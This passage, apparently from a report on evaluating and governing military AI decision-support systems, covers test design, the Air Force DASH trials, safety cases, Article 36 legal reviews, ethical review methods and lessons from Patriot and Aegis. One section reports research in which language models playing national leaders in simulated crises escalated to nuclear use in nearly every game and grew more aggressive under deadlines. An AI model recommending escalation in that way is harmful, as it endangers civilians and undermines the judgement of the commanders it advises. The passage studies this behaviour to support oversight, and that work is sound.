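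Updates weaken the bound because the trials tested the old version. The 18th Airborne Corps worked in 90-day development rounds, so a six-month trial would have ended with results for a version no longer in use. Testers can run stored cases through each new version automatically, and the manual tells them to automate as much as possible. This tests the software well but doesn't show whether users have noticed that it now makes different mistakes. Stored cases also become less reliable as tests when they are reused. Even if developers never see the hidden set, they see the scores, and after twenty rounds of keeping whatever scored best, they have partly fitted the model to that set. The manual calls for the independent set to grow over time, which helps if the new cases come from recent operations.

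### When both checks fail on the same picture

A reviewer and the software may fail on the same cases, as two reviewers who use the same map might. If their errors were unrelated, and the software misjudged 10% of nominations and the reviewer 20%, both would misjudge the same nomination 2% of the time, or in roughly 5 of the cell's 240.

Usually, though, some pictures are hard for both the software and the reviewer. In the next table, 40 of the 240 nominations show decoys or vehicles under trees. A reviewer's error rate is the share of pictures they would misjudge without seeing the software's answer. The figures are illustrative.

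| Nominations | Software wrong | Reviewer's error rate | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 easy | 4 | 12% | 0.5 |
| 40 hard | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| All 240 | 24 (10%) | 20% | 12.5 |
| All 240, if errors were unrelated | 24 (10%) | 20% | 4.8 |

The overall error rates in the last two rows are the same, but more than twice as many invalid nominations get past both checks when the software and the reviewer find the same cases hard. In that case, the reviewer judges 80% of all pictures correctly but catches only 48% of the software's errors. The table leaves out over-reliance on the software, which would make the reviewer even less accurate on pictures the software has marked as targets.

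Testers need to give the software and the reviewers the same cases and count how often both fail, because testing them separately cannot reveal this overlap. The best design compares people alone, the machine alone, and people using the machine. If people using the machine do no better than the machine alone, the reviewers are adding delay without reducing errors, although the force may have other reasons to keep them.

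### The DASH trials

The best-known recent trials of this kind are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each took about two weeks in Las Vegas. Software developers sat with air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, and built tools for one part of the managers' job. Henley (2025) describes the first trial in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The battle managers worked through a simulated fight with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software, and assessors compared the two. The table summarises what officials have published.

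| Trial in 2025 | Task | Developers | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (April) | Decide which actions against something on the battlefield are possible, permissible and desirable | Four companies, one military team | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Machine errors on par with human ones |
| Second (July) | Choose the best available weapon for a target | Six companies, one military team | Ten plans in about 8 seconds; people took 16 minutes for three | Error rates similar to people's; one tool about 70% valid |
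| Third (autumn) | Propose whole courses of action | Six companies, one military team | Under a minute; people took about 19 | Best tool 97% viable; people 48% |

The gain in speed is so large that some of it would remain after almost any correction, though its size depends on what officials count. For the second trial, DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes the project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) uses another officer's figures to calculate a 400-fold gain in speed per plan. In the first trial, people did the baseline before they got the tools, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Having half of the crews start with the software would have controlled for this.

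The evidence on the quality of the plans is harder to interpret. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said after the second trial that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Developers had only two weeks to write the software, and officials said the tool that scored 70% would have scored above 90% with one correction, but nobody reported repeating the trial with that correction.

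Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of every 300 would be unusable. Officials have not published the share of valid solutions among the top three or four, which matters much more than the overall share because no battle manager will read 300 solutions.

The apparent complete reversal in the third trial, 97% for machines against 48% for people in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, is based on comparing the best of seven machine tools with typical human performance. The best of seven tools will look good partly by luck. A fair comparison would set the best tool against the best human crew, or the average tool against the average crew. Henley also does not give the number of plans. If 32 of 33 plans were viable, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 85%, and lower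 still if many of the plans were variations on one idea.

Ohlund acknowledged other limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The problems covered space, cyber and naval operations that Air Force crews do not normally plan, and one participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of new material, and the organisers deliberately put the crews under stress. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. The 19-minute comparison does not count this preparation, which someone in a real headquarters would have to do, perhaps every time the orders changed. The simulation in the third trial did not include weather, which had caused problems for the tools in the second, so organisers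 announced storms and closed airfields by hand.

The result is still good evidence that software can outperform tired, inexperienced planners on unfamiliar problems when someone has prepared the data well, and many planners in a war will be tired and inexperienced. It is much weaker evidence that software can outperform an experienced crew doing its usual work.

Someone also had to decide which plans were "viable and tactically valid". Breaking Defense writes only that the Air Force evaluated them. The published accounts do not name the judges, give their criteria or mention whether they knew which plans came from a machine. Judges who knew might have rated the software's plans too generously or too harshly. The usual solution is to have at least two experts rate each plan without knowing its origin, and to report how often they agree. If two experienced planners disagree about a fifth of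 the plans, a score of 97% depends as much on who judged the plans as on the software.

The trials also leave open whether users could spot a bad plan. The 97% figure covers the plans the machine proposed, but the force needs to know which plans people approved. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that some of the plans were about "80% solutions" and that working with them increased her trust. Her account is encouraging about usability, but users' trust could rise whether they caught every bad plan or none. Claude had described the errors in the second trial as subtle, which makes them hard to catch without the relevant expertise.

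Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for starting with narrow uses, because operators then have a good idea of what a right answer looks like. The DASH trials tested broader uses. One battle manager in the second trial said that the software suggested space and naval options that would never have occurred to him, and that he lacked the training to use them fully. The tools helped most where users were least able to check them. Organisers could measure how well crews check the suggestions by slipping unworkable plans into the list and counting how many each crew approves. This test would take little effort to add to the next trial.

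The 2026 experiments have moved on to combining tools. In May, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, one tool identified objects, a second matched weapons to them and a third wrote the plans. A captain said his team completed five or six tasks in the time one used to take. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, adds that software showed crews and developers in real time how each run was going, but gives no error rates. Error rates matter more when tools depend on each other. The Air Force's model divides making an executable plan into 13 steps, one of which is proposing courses of action. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time, errors were unrelated and nobody corrected them, only about 67% of plans would be free of mistakes.

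### Language models in simulated crises

Language models can also advise on questions with no checkable answer, such as whether to respond to a border clash with a warning or a strike. Researchers have tested the models mainly by having them play out invented crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all the games, and no model ever chose to give in. One model was restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This last finding is probably the most useful for a headquarters, because almost every question there comes with a deadline.

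Earlier studies used models that are now obsolete, so their results are a poor guide to how a current model behaves. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put copies of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 in charge of eight imaginary countries, and found that all five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but differed significantly over particular actions. These studies suggest that a tendency to escalate has appeared in several generations of models, and so is worth testing for in the next one.

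The basic weakness of these games as tests of an adviser is that the models played the leader. A staff officer who asks a model for options can ignore the violent ones. To learn whether the advice is dangerous, researchers would have to give it to some commanders and not others, then compare their decisions. A model can also presumably tell that it is in a game, and it learned partly from novels and war games, in which crises tend to escalate. Its choices may follow the pattern of those stories and not show what it would recommend to a real general.

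Testers also have no correct answers against which to score strategic advice. They can check whether software found a truck, but nobody knows whether a blockade would have ended an invented crisis peacefully. They can still look for faults under any theory of strategy, such as inventing a troop movement, ignoring an explicit limit in the orders, or changing the recommendation when only the names of the countries change.

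Simulated crises are therefore better at finding faults than at clearing a model for use. One game in which a model recommends a nuclear strike because of a deadline gives the force something definite to investigate. A clean record proves much less, because a model that never escalated in 21 independent games could still have a true escalation rate as high as 13% per game. The next real crisis will also not closely resemble any of those games.

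Simpler tests can find other problems. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), Brazilian fighter pilots rated language models' answers to questions about air combat, which were based on passages the system retrieved from a tactics manual. Every pilot gave every model a 3 for its answer about the weaknesses of one formation. Since changing the model made no difference, the fault was probably in the retrieved passages. The system retrieved five passages for each question, but because of its length limit, only about three reached the model in full. Testing the models alone would have missed this. The panel was too small to compare the models, and good answers about a manual don't show that a model would give good advice in a crisis.

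### Making the case that a system is safe enough

By this stage a force may have error rates for the software, the rate at which its reviewers catch errors, results from some exercises and a list of concerns. A safety case organises this material into a structured argument that the risk is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and lists the assumptions so that others can challenge them.

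The main claim for the example cell might be that no more than 3% of approved strikes will be invalid if reviewers get at most 100 nominations per shift. The supporting claims in the table are invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% of nominations are invalid | Withheld cases from this district | The enemy moves into the woods or brings decoys |
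| Reviewers catch at least 74% of those | They caught 160 of 200 planted errors | Real errors differ from the planted ones |
| Each check gets 15 minutes | Shift records and the limit of 100 | Twelve nominations arrive at once |
| The trials used the current software | Version records | The supplier updates the matching model |

The main claim follows by arithmetic. Of 100 nominations, 10 are invalid, and reviewers miss 2.6 of them. If reviewers also wrongly reject 5% of the 90 valid nominations, they approve 85.5 valid ones and 2.6 invalid ones, so just under 3% of the 88.1 approved strikes are invalid. If decoys double the share of invalid nominations to 20%, that figure rises to 6.4% without any change in the software or the reviewers. The force should therefore watch the share of invalid nominations most closely.

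A 3% error rate means two or three wrong strikes every shift, and some might hit an empty field while others hit a clinic. Whether it is lawful and decent to accept this cannot be settled by arithmetic. The ethical and legal reviewers have to decide, but they at least have a specific figure to discuss.

Safety cases can also go badly wrong when their writers assume from the start that a system is safe, since they then tend to collect evidence for that conclusion. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed key dangers, and that the people who prepared it had treated it as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

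The best protection is an assessor from outside the programme whose job is to find flaws in the argument. For the cell, this person would ask who chose the 200 planted errors, whether any of them involved a clinic missing from the map, and what happened to the trials that were not counted. The assessor needs access to the raw results, enough knowledge of AI to understand them, and the authority to delay the system. The Pentagon's test office used to have more people who could do this.

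## Reviewing ethics and legality before use

The example cell's safety case supports the claim that just under 3% of approved strikes will be invalid if the cell's reviewers get at most 100 nominations per shift. Lawyers and ethical reviewers must then decide whether the force may use the cell on those terms. The lawyers check it against the state's legal obligations. The ethical reviewers' job is less definite, and much of it is looking for choices about people's lives that nobody in the force has knowingly made.

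### The legal weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review by any state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". It must not use a weapon that would break the law in all circumstances, and the reviewers have to set conditions on the use of one that would do so only in some.

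The treaty lets each state choose its reviewers. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that some states have standing committees, but that a single official, or in principle a commander with a legal adviser, can also conduct the review. Buchan doubts that review by a commander suits complex AI. Few commanders can call in the engineers who trained a model, and the review also covers human rights and environmental law.

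Reviewers don't need to be engineers, but they have to understand how the developers trained the system, the test results and what effects to expect. They cannot rely on the seller's opinion or another state's review, partly because the buyer may use the system differently. For the example cell, they would need the safety case, the results behind it, the reviewers' procedures and a statement of where the commander intends to operate. They assess that expected use rather than every possible misuse.

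The lawyers first look for a rule that specifically bans or restricts the system, then turn to general rules such as distinction and proportionality. Commanders usually apply those general rules attack by attack, so a reviewer in a ministry cannot determine in advance whether each attack will comply, but can check whether the system makes the rules harder to follow. Buchan imagines an armed ground vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse on rough ground in the rain. The reviewer could approve it with a checklist of conditions for commanders.

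For the cell, the conditions might be a limit of 100 nominations per shift and no use in woodland until testers have tried the system there. Reviewers can also restrict a system to defence or to predictable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If no workable condition is enough, they can conclude that the state cannot lawfully use the system.

Article 36 does not require anyone to assess a system's ethics, efficiency or cost, so a lawful system may still be a bad idea. Some lawyers would make part of the ethical assessment a legal matter through the Martens Clause, a passage in the protocol that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. Testing weapons directly against those phrases would count heavily against autonomous weapons that target people. Buchan thinks state practice does not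 support such a test, and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules.

Compliance appears poor. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The true number may be higher because states usually keep reviews secret. The United States, which has not joined, reviews new weapons as a matter of policy.

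### Software that keeps changing

The cell's software is harder to review than a rifle because it may change every 90 days, while a rifle is much the same ten years after a lawyer approves it. Even a version that doesn't change is hard to review. Buchan points out that developers cannot always explain why a neural network performs well, so a good record may be partly luck. An enemy might also alter the appearance of a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle.

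States and scholars disagree about when a weapon should be reviewed again. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. Modifying defensive network software to attack an enemy's network would count, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. A change in the law, such as a new treaty the state joins, also counts. Australia goes further and plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their life, including while they are in service. In guidance from 2016, Britain promised further review after any change in a system's use or capability.

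The table applies Buchan's test to the example cell. The judgements are illustrative.

| Event | New review? |
|---|---|
| The supplier makes the maps load faster | No |
| The supplier retrains the model that matches reports | Only if its behaviour changes materially, which nobody knows until testers rerun their stored cases |
| The commander moves the cell from desert to woodland | Yes, because the expected use has changed, though the software has not |
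| The commander raises the limit from 100 nominations to 240 | Yes, because reviewers can no longer check each one properly |
| The state joins a treaty that covers such systems | Yes |

The test is weakest in the second row. Someone has to judge whether an update is material before they know much about its effects, and that person will often work for the programme that wants the update. The reviewers could reduce this problem by setting a threshold beforehand, for example by requiring a new review whenever an update changes the software's answer on more than 2% of the stored cases, or on any case involving a protected site.

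Systems that keep learning in the field are even harder to review because they can change without anyone releasing an update. Reviewers could approve only frozen versions, but these would adapt more slowly to new decoys. Cyber weapons also change after their first review, and *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on experience with them to suggest when changes in a learning system should lead to a new review.

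### Whether decision support needs a review

The treaty does not define "weapon", "means" or "method", so lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only advises. According to an ICRC (2022) blog post, the debate about autonomous weapons often overlooks decision aids, which have no suitable forum of their own.

Buchan argues that many of them do need a review. On a common definition, a means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Israel's Lavender system lists suspected fighters, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures to attack, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Buchan counts all three as means of warfare, even though people make the final decisions. Klonowska (2020), in *Article 36*, considers the treaty unclear on this point but argues that such systems are at least methods of warfare,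 so states must review them.

The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, which leaves out most decision-support software. A practical argument for this narrow scope is that staff planning an attack also use weather forecasts, spreadsheets and email, and lawyers could not review every program that affects a strike.

Buchan tries to avoid this by excluding software that maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate. But that boundary can be awkward, as the example cell shows. The model that matches signals with trucks would clearly need a review, but the map might not, even though the strike on the clinic would happen because nobody had added the clinic to the map. It would be better to review the whole process that turns data into nominations, including whoever updates the map.

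Even on the narrow reading, some systems that combine advice and action need a review. The Netherlands and Switzerland accept that reviewers must consider a targeting sensor when it is a critical part of a missile system. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon because nothing interrupts the chain from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. By the same reasoning, a satellite, a drone and a gun that together strike targets with no person between them would need to be reviewed as one weapon.

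The case for reviewing targeting software seems stronger than the case against. Commanders must verify targets whether or not Article 36 applies, and they need to know when they can rely on the software to do so. A state that rejects the argument that Article 36 requires a review can still order one as policy, as the United States already does for weapons.

### Checklists, directives and toolkits

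Australian defence scientists published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* in 2021, after a workshop with military, academic and industry participants. It was a technical report and not official policy. Its users consider five questions: who is responsible for the AI, how people control it, why anyone should trust it, how a force can use it lawfully, and how people record its actions. They then work through three documents:

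1. A **checklist**, in which the team describes the military context, the decisions the AI supports and how it works with its operators.
2. A **risk matrix**, in which the team lists each ethical risk, what it will do about it and who is responsible for doing so.
3. For riskier projects, a **legal and ethical assurance plan**, in which the contractor sets out how it will meet its obligations.

The matrix is probably the most useful of these, because a risk such as "a reviewer may approve a strike from an old picture" is harder to ignore when a named person has to deal with it by a set date.

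In 2024, the British defence ministry published JSP 936, a directive that its staff must follow. Each main part of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams assess their ethical risks against the ministry's principles, record the result and repeat the assessment as the system changes. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The directive gives reviewers more authority than a worksheet would, but a team that rates its own project as low-risk faces less scrutiny.

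The Pentagon's AI office released the Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. Its users follow six steps, abbreviated as SHIELD: set foundations, hone them into concrete requirements, improve the system, evaluate its status, log what they did, and detect problems through continuous monitoring. The toolkit was voluntary from the start, and its present status is uncertain. The Pentagon's leaders have since prioritized faster deployment. In October 2026, the congressional watchdog found that projects do not always follow the department's AI guidelines, which suggests that a voluntary toolkit has limited influence.

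### From values to requirements

The computer scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues developed value-sensitive design for civilian technology from the 1990s. It starts before there is a system to check. Designers work out who a product will affect and which of those people's values are at stake, study what those people want, and examine how technical features help or harm those values. They repeat these investigations as the design develops.

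Turning a value into something an engineer can build is the hard part. For the cell, the designers might go from "protect bystanders" to "do not rely on an outdated count of people" and then to "block approval near homes if the picture is more than ten minutes old", which someone can test. Villagers who will live near the targets have as much at stake as the officer using the screen, but the force can hardly interview people in enemy territory. Designers therefore have to rely on substitutes, such as aid workers or people who have lived through air strikes elsewhere.

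TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, has developed methods specifically for military teams of people and machines. As van Diggelen describes them, the methods rest on the principle that people must make all the moral decisions. Analysts first identify choices that affect human values, such as who bears a risk of death. Designers then arrange the team so that a person makes each of those choices with enough time and information. Finally, evaluators test whether people actually make those choices under this arrangement.

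People can make moral decisions about a weapon long before it fires. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, by Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, gives the fictional example of a base in a city where suicide bombers keep driving cars at the gate. The armed forces choose to make rapid-fire guns available, the base commander has them installed, and a guard orders them to fire. There is too little space to keep the base's own personnel completely out of the target zone. The commander's decision creates that danger, and the guard cannot remove it in the seconds before a car arrives.

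Heijnen and colleagues connect four feedback loops: governance, design, development and operation. Lawmakers and policymakers set the rules for designers, designers' plans guide developers, and developers build the system that operators use. Feedback about problems goes in the opposite direction, from operators back to lawmakers and policymakers. If guards at the gate regularly have to fire with colleagues in the way, the designers should hear about it, and the ministry may have to reconsider the rule that allowed the guns.

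### A moral decision in the example cell

TNO's method can be applied to the cell by listing the cell's choices and asking who makes each one. The table shows four of these choices, and all the details are illustrative.

| Choice | Who makes it | What the ethical reviewers find |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a shape in a picture is a truck | Software | A factual question, which testing can cover |
| How old a picture may be when counting people nearby | The supplier, who set the limit at 60 minutes | A moral decision that nobody in the force has made |
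| Whether to jam the headquarters or strike it | Officer | A moral decision by the right person, if the screen offers both |
| Whether the expected harm is excessive | Officer | A moral decision by the right person, but based on the count in the second row |

The supplier's engineer may have chosen 60 minutes because it suited the satellite's schedule. This hardly matters in a desert, but in a village a family can come home five minutes after the picture is taken, and the officer will still see "no civilians nearby". Testing the software's accuracy would not reveal this problem, because it would happen even if the software counted the people in every picture perfectly.

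Because of this finding, the ethical reviewers now require a person, with the software's help, to order a new image and count the people for every nomination within 200 metres of a home. Under the original allocation, based on interdependence analysis, the software counted the people and an analyst could order a new image. The software still does the count for other nominations, but the commander sets how old the image can be.

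If a quarter of nominations are that close to a home and each of those takes five extra minutes to check, the average check takes 16.25 minutes instead of 15, and the cell can handle about 8% fewer nominations per shift. That reduction seems acceptable, though the commander might disagree during an offensive.

Other assessors might divide the table differently. Mistaking a civilian truck for a military one can kill its driver, so the first row also affects human values. If every choice that can get someone killed is a moral decision, people would have to take back nearly the whole targeting cycle. The method needs a narrower definition of a moral decision for this kind of work, perhaps one that covers only choices in which someone must weigh one person's interests against another's or against a military gain. The 60-minute limit would still count as a moral decision because it trades the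 villagers' safety for speed.

### Mapping the controls

The reviewers also need to see how their conditions fit with the other controls on the cell. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum propose a framework for this that Boardman and McNeish consider perhaps the most comprehensive in the literature. It has three layers (governance, sociotechnical and technical) and three periods (before, during and after deployment). The entries in the first two rows come from Boardman and McNeish's examples, and those in the third from the example cell.

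| Layer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Article 36 review, national AI policy | Rules of engagement, legal advice to commanders | Evaluating the policy, sharing good practice |
| Sociotechnical | Training, function allocation | Operating procedures, recording who is responsible | Analysing incidents, reviewing the training |
| Technical | Tests on withheld cases | Age of the picture on screen, working abort link | Logs of each nomination and approval |

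An empty box indicates a gap, such as the lack of civilian harm records that Overton criticised in Britain. Boardman and McNeish add that a force can use the framework over a system's whole life or for a single operation.

However, a full table can be falsely reassuring, because the framework is useful for finding missing controls but poor for judging existing ones. An operating procedure that nobody has read counts as much in the table as an abort link that the crew tests every week.

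The NATO research group HFM-330 published its final report in December 2025, after several years of work on human control of AI. The group identified 17 potential approaches, including design practices, measures of situational awareness and organisational training, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). Nordic Defence Sector reports that the group stresses there is no universal solution and hopes the list will lead to further research on practical ones. The list therefore offers candidates for a force to try, but it does not show how well any of them works.

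The group also uses a "bow-tie" model to show how the approaches relate to each other. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) developed the model in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*. It extends from a single team of humans and machines through larger systems and organisations to society and the global environment. They intend it to help designers balance local and global concerns.

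Suppose an officer in the cell has only two minutes to approve a strike. At the smallest scale, a designer might improve the screen. At larger scales, the designer might find that headquarters demands a fixed number of strikes or that the ministry has not paid for enough reviewers, and a better screen will not fix either problem. The map's breadth is also its main drawback, since a project manager who has to consider society and the environment may not know where to start.

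### Do the reviews make a difference?

There is little evidence that these methods change designs. The FCAS Forum, an expert group on the ethics of a European combat aircraft project, tried a checklist for trustworthy AI on several planned uses. It found the questions very relevant and reported consequences for the aircraft's design and operation. This is encouraging, but the same people applied the checklist and judged its value, and "consequences" could range from adding a warning light to abandoning an autonomous mode.

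A more convincing test would give 20 design teams the same brief, have half use a method, and count how many in each group found a planted fault like the 60-minute picture. Nobody appears to have published such a test. NATO STO, the alliance's research organisation, called for robust measures of human control after a symposium on the subject, which suggests specialists also see this gap.

It is also unclear how often different assessors agree. Suppose two people each mark a third of the cell's choices as moral decisions. If they chose at random, they would agree on about 56%, so 60% agreement would be hardly better than chance. The FCAS group concluded that it could not sort planned uses strictly into ethical and unethical ones, because their designs and operation were too closely connected. Disagreement does less harm if the purpose is to find problems, because two assessors who notice different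 faults are more useful than two who notice the same one. But a ministry that uses their rating to decide who must approve a project needs them to agree.

Legal reviewers usually work for the government that wants the weapon, often in the same ministry. Outsiders cannot check their work if it is secret, and Buchan writes that secrecy can lead to inconsistent reviews and to doubts about whether states conduct them at all. Practitioners can reply, with some justification, that outsiders would lack access to classified test results and that engineers speak more openly to colleagues. Governments have begun to share their procedures voluntarily. Officials described their national practices at a meeting in Geneva in March 2025, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Comparing procedures may spread good practice, but it does not show whether a particular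 review was honest. Reviewers inside a ministry are more independent if someone other than the programme's manager decides their promotions.

Speed is probably the greatest threat to all of these reviews. The NATO symposium's summary warns that human factors may become "the first victim of speed (again)". With a new software version every 90 days, a six-week review would take up nearly half the time between versions, and a manager would be tempted to call every update minor.

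Practitioners who want to keep the reviews without losing pace propose starting them earlier. Article 36 already applies when a state begins to study a weapon. Buchan suggests a light review at that stage, a more intensive one during development and a shorter one before adoption if nothing important has changed. Heijnen and colleagues similarly criticise committees and debates for often being one-time exercises, and want users' feedback to reach the people who make the rules. One risk of early involvement is that a lawyer who has helped shape a system for two years may find it hard to reject.

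A force that needs a system quickly can also approve it for only part of its intended use. The example cell could be used in the desert, where it has been tested, while reviewers wait for test results from the woods. The commander would have a useful system immediately, but would have to follow the restriction even if the enemy moved into the woods.

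## Fitting the roles into the organisation

Approving the example cell only for desert use protects nobody if its commander can waive the restriction or if the next reviewers never hear of it. The Lieber Institute warns against assuming that adding a technology to existing routines is enough to improve performance. Much depends on who fills the posts, what they have practised, who outranks whom and what the supplier agreed to deliver. The table gives invented examples of how the cell's organisation could change the reviewers' job.

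| Cause | The role on paper | The role in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Three people review targets | One spends half of each shift preparing the commander's briefing |
| Training | Reviewers can reject any nomination | They have practised approving nominations but never defending a rejection |
| Doctrine | Unchecked nominations wait | A standing order lets them through during an offensive |
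| Rank | Any analyst can cancel a strike | A sergeant hesitates to cancel a target that a colonel chose |
| Procurement | Reviewers see which sensor produced each report | The contract omitted that display, and adding it takes six months |

Staff turnover alone could invalidate the cell's safety case, which assumed that reviewers catch at least 74% of invalid nominations. Suppose experienced reviewers catch 80% and newcomers 50%, and that each reviewer stays a year and takes three months to become experienced. Newcomers then do a quarter of the reviewing, so the cell catches 72.5% on average. At 100 nominations per shift, 3.1% of approved strikes would be invalid, just over the promised 3%. If all three reviewers arrive on the same day, the figure is 5.5% for their first three months. Staggering their arrival would take almost no effort, but the personnel office that sets the dates has probably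 never seen the safety case.

### Lessons from coal mines

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) traces research on sociotechnical systems to Eric Trist's work on British coal mining around 1950. Small teams of miners used to cut the coal, load it and prop up the roof themselves. When new machinery came in, managers gave each shift only one part of this work, and faults left by one shift held up the next. Trist and his colleagues later found miners who used similar machinery but shared the tasks and organised themselves. These miners produced more and missed fewer shifts, which suggested that managers had more choice about how to organise the work than they had thought.

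The social scientist Albert Cherns condensed such research into a list of design principles in 1976. Three ideas from this tradition are especially useful for a targeting cell:

- **Design people's work and the technology together.** Müller and colleagues cite research that improving only one of them, usually the technology, creates unplanned interactions that harm the whole. Buying faster matching software without adding reviewers would be an example.
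- **Specify no more than necessary.** The cell needs a firm rule that someone checks for separate sources before approval. The reviewers can decide among themselves who does it and in what order.
- **Deal with problems where they arise.** An analyst who notices that a clinic is missing from the map should be able to block nominations near it immediately. If the correction has to go through headquarters to the supplier, the cell may work from the wrong map for days.

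These principles come mostly from civilian workplaces, and the second is awkward for armed forces, which rely on detailed procedures partly so that tired people who have never met can work together. When a mistake can kill someone, a lot of procedural detail can reasonably count as "necessary". But a procedure cannot replace judgement in a situation its writers did not foresee, and the US Army's training for Patriot crews relied too heavily on procedure.

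### Patriot in 2003

The Army had good reasons to automate Patriot. Ballistic missiles arrive very fast, and *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) credits the system's automatic mode with successes against them in both wars with Iraq, though other analysts dispute the 1991 results. The researchers, who studied Patriot for the Army's research laboratory, also report "an unacceptable number of fratricidal engagements", which they attribute to the system misclassifying what it tracked.

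A British Tornado was returning to Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British board of inquiry, the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked its own communications links to the wider network. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. The board thought a short delay would probably have been enough for the computer to reclassify the aircraft, but the US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

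The second fatal incident followed an attempt to put people back in charge. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, batteries had begun to keep their launchers on standby so that Patriot could not fire by itself. On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens, and headquarters told a battery to make its launchers ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready and killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. The precaution worked only if everyone who could take the launchers off standby knew which mode the battery was in.

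American boards of inquiry criticised training that, in Hawley and colleagues' account, emphasised "rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Crews learned to respond to a given display with a given action. Hawley and colleagues divide the knowledge a crew needs into three kinds: facts and rules about air defence, the ability to work out what to do in a particular situation, and the button presses that carry it out. Classrooms taught the facts and rules, and simulators taught the button presses, but hardly anyone taught crews to work out what to do. A crew trained this way would know how to engage a missile but would not have practised questioning whether the target really was a missile.

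Their remedy is deliberate practice, with realistic scenarios, a proper review after each exercise and enough time to become expert. They also draw on research in favour of training operators to trust automation appropriately rather than more, by teaching them how reliable it is, why it fails and in which conditions. Such training would have helped a crew that knew Patriot sometimes reported missiles that were not there. The training is also expensive, because operators often have to learn both manual and automatic operation. A force that buys automation to make up for a lack of trained people may therefore find that its operators need better training.

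Hawley and colleagues also take up Lisanne Bainbridge's warning that automated systems may be "riding on the skills" of people who once did the work by hand. The example cell's first reviewers used to match signals themselves, but their successors will not have done so. Highly skilled operators can recover their grasp of the situation faster after an interruption, which suggests that a force should train new reviewers to match some signals manually, although software now does this. This advice comes largely from research on other kinds of work, and Hawley and colleagues did not test whether crews trained this way shoot down fewer friendly aircraft.

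### Aegis and the Vincennes

Scharre describes how crews of the US Navy's Aegis system decide beforehand what they want it to do. They write rules, called doctrine statements, for tracks with particular characteristics such as speed, altitude and direction, and the captain approves the rules. The system's modes automate different amounts of the engagement, but only Auto-Special lets the ship fire without further human action. A physical switch can also block firing. Scharre contrasts this with Patriot, whose crews had come to trust the system's decisions. On his account, Aegis crews use automation to carry out the captain's intentions, and the Navy trains them intensively to understand what the system will do.

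The Aegis model is attractive for the example cell because it makes a named commander responsible for the automatic rules and requires the crew to discuss them in advance. But Aegis was also on board the USS Vincennes, the cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

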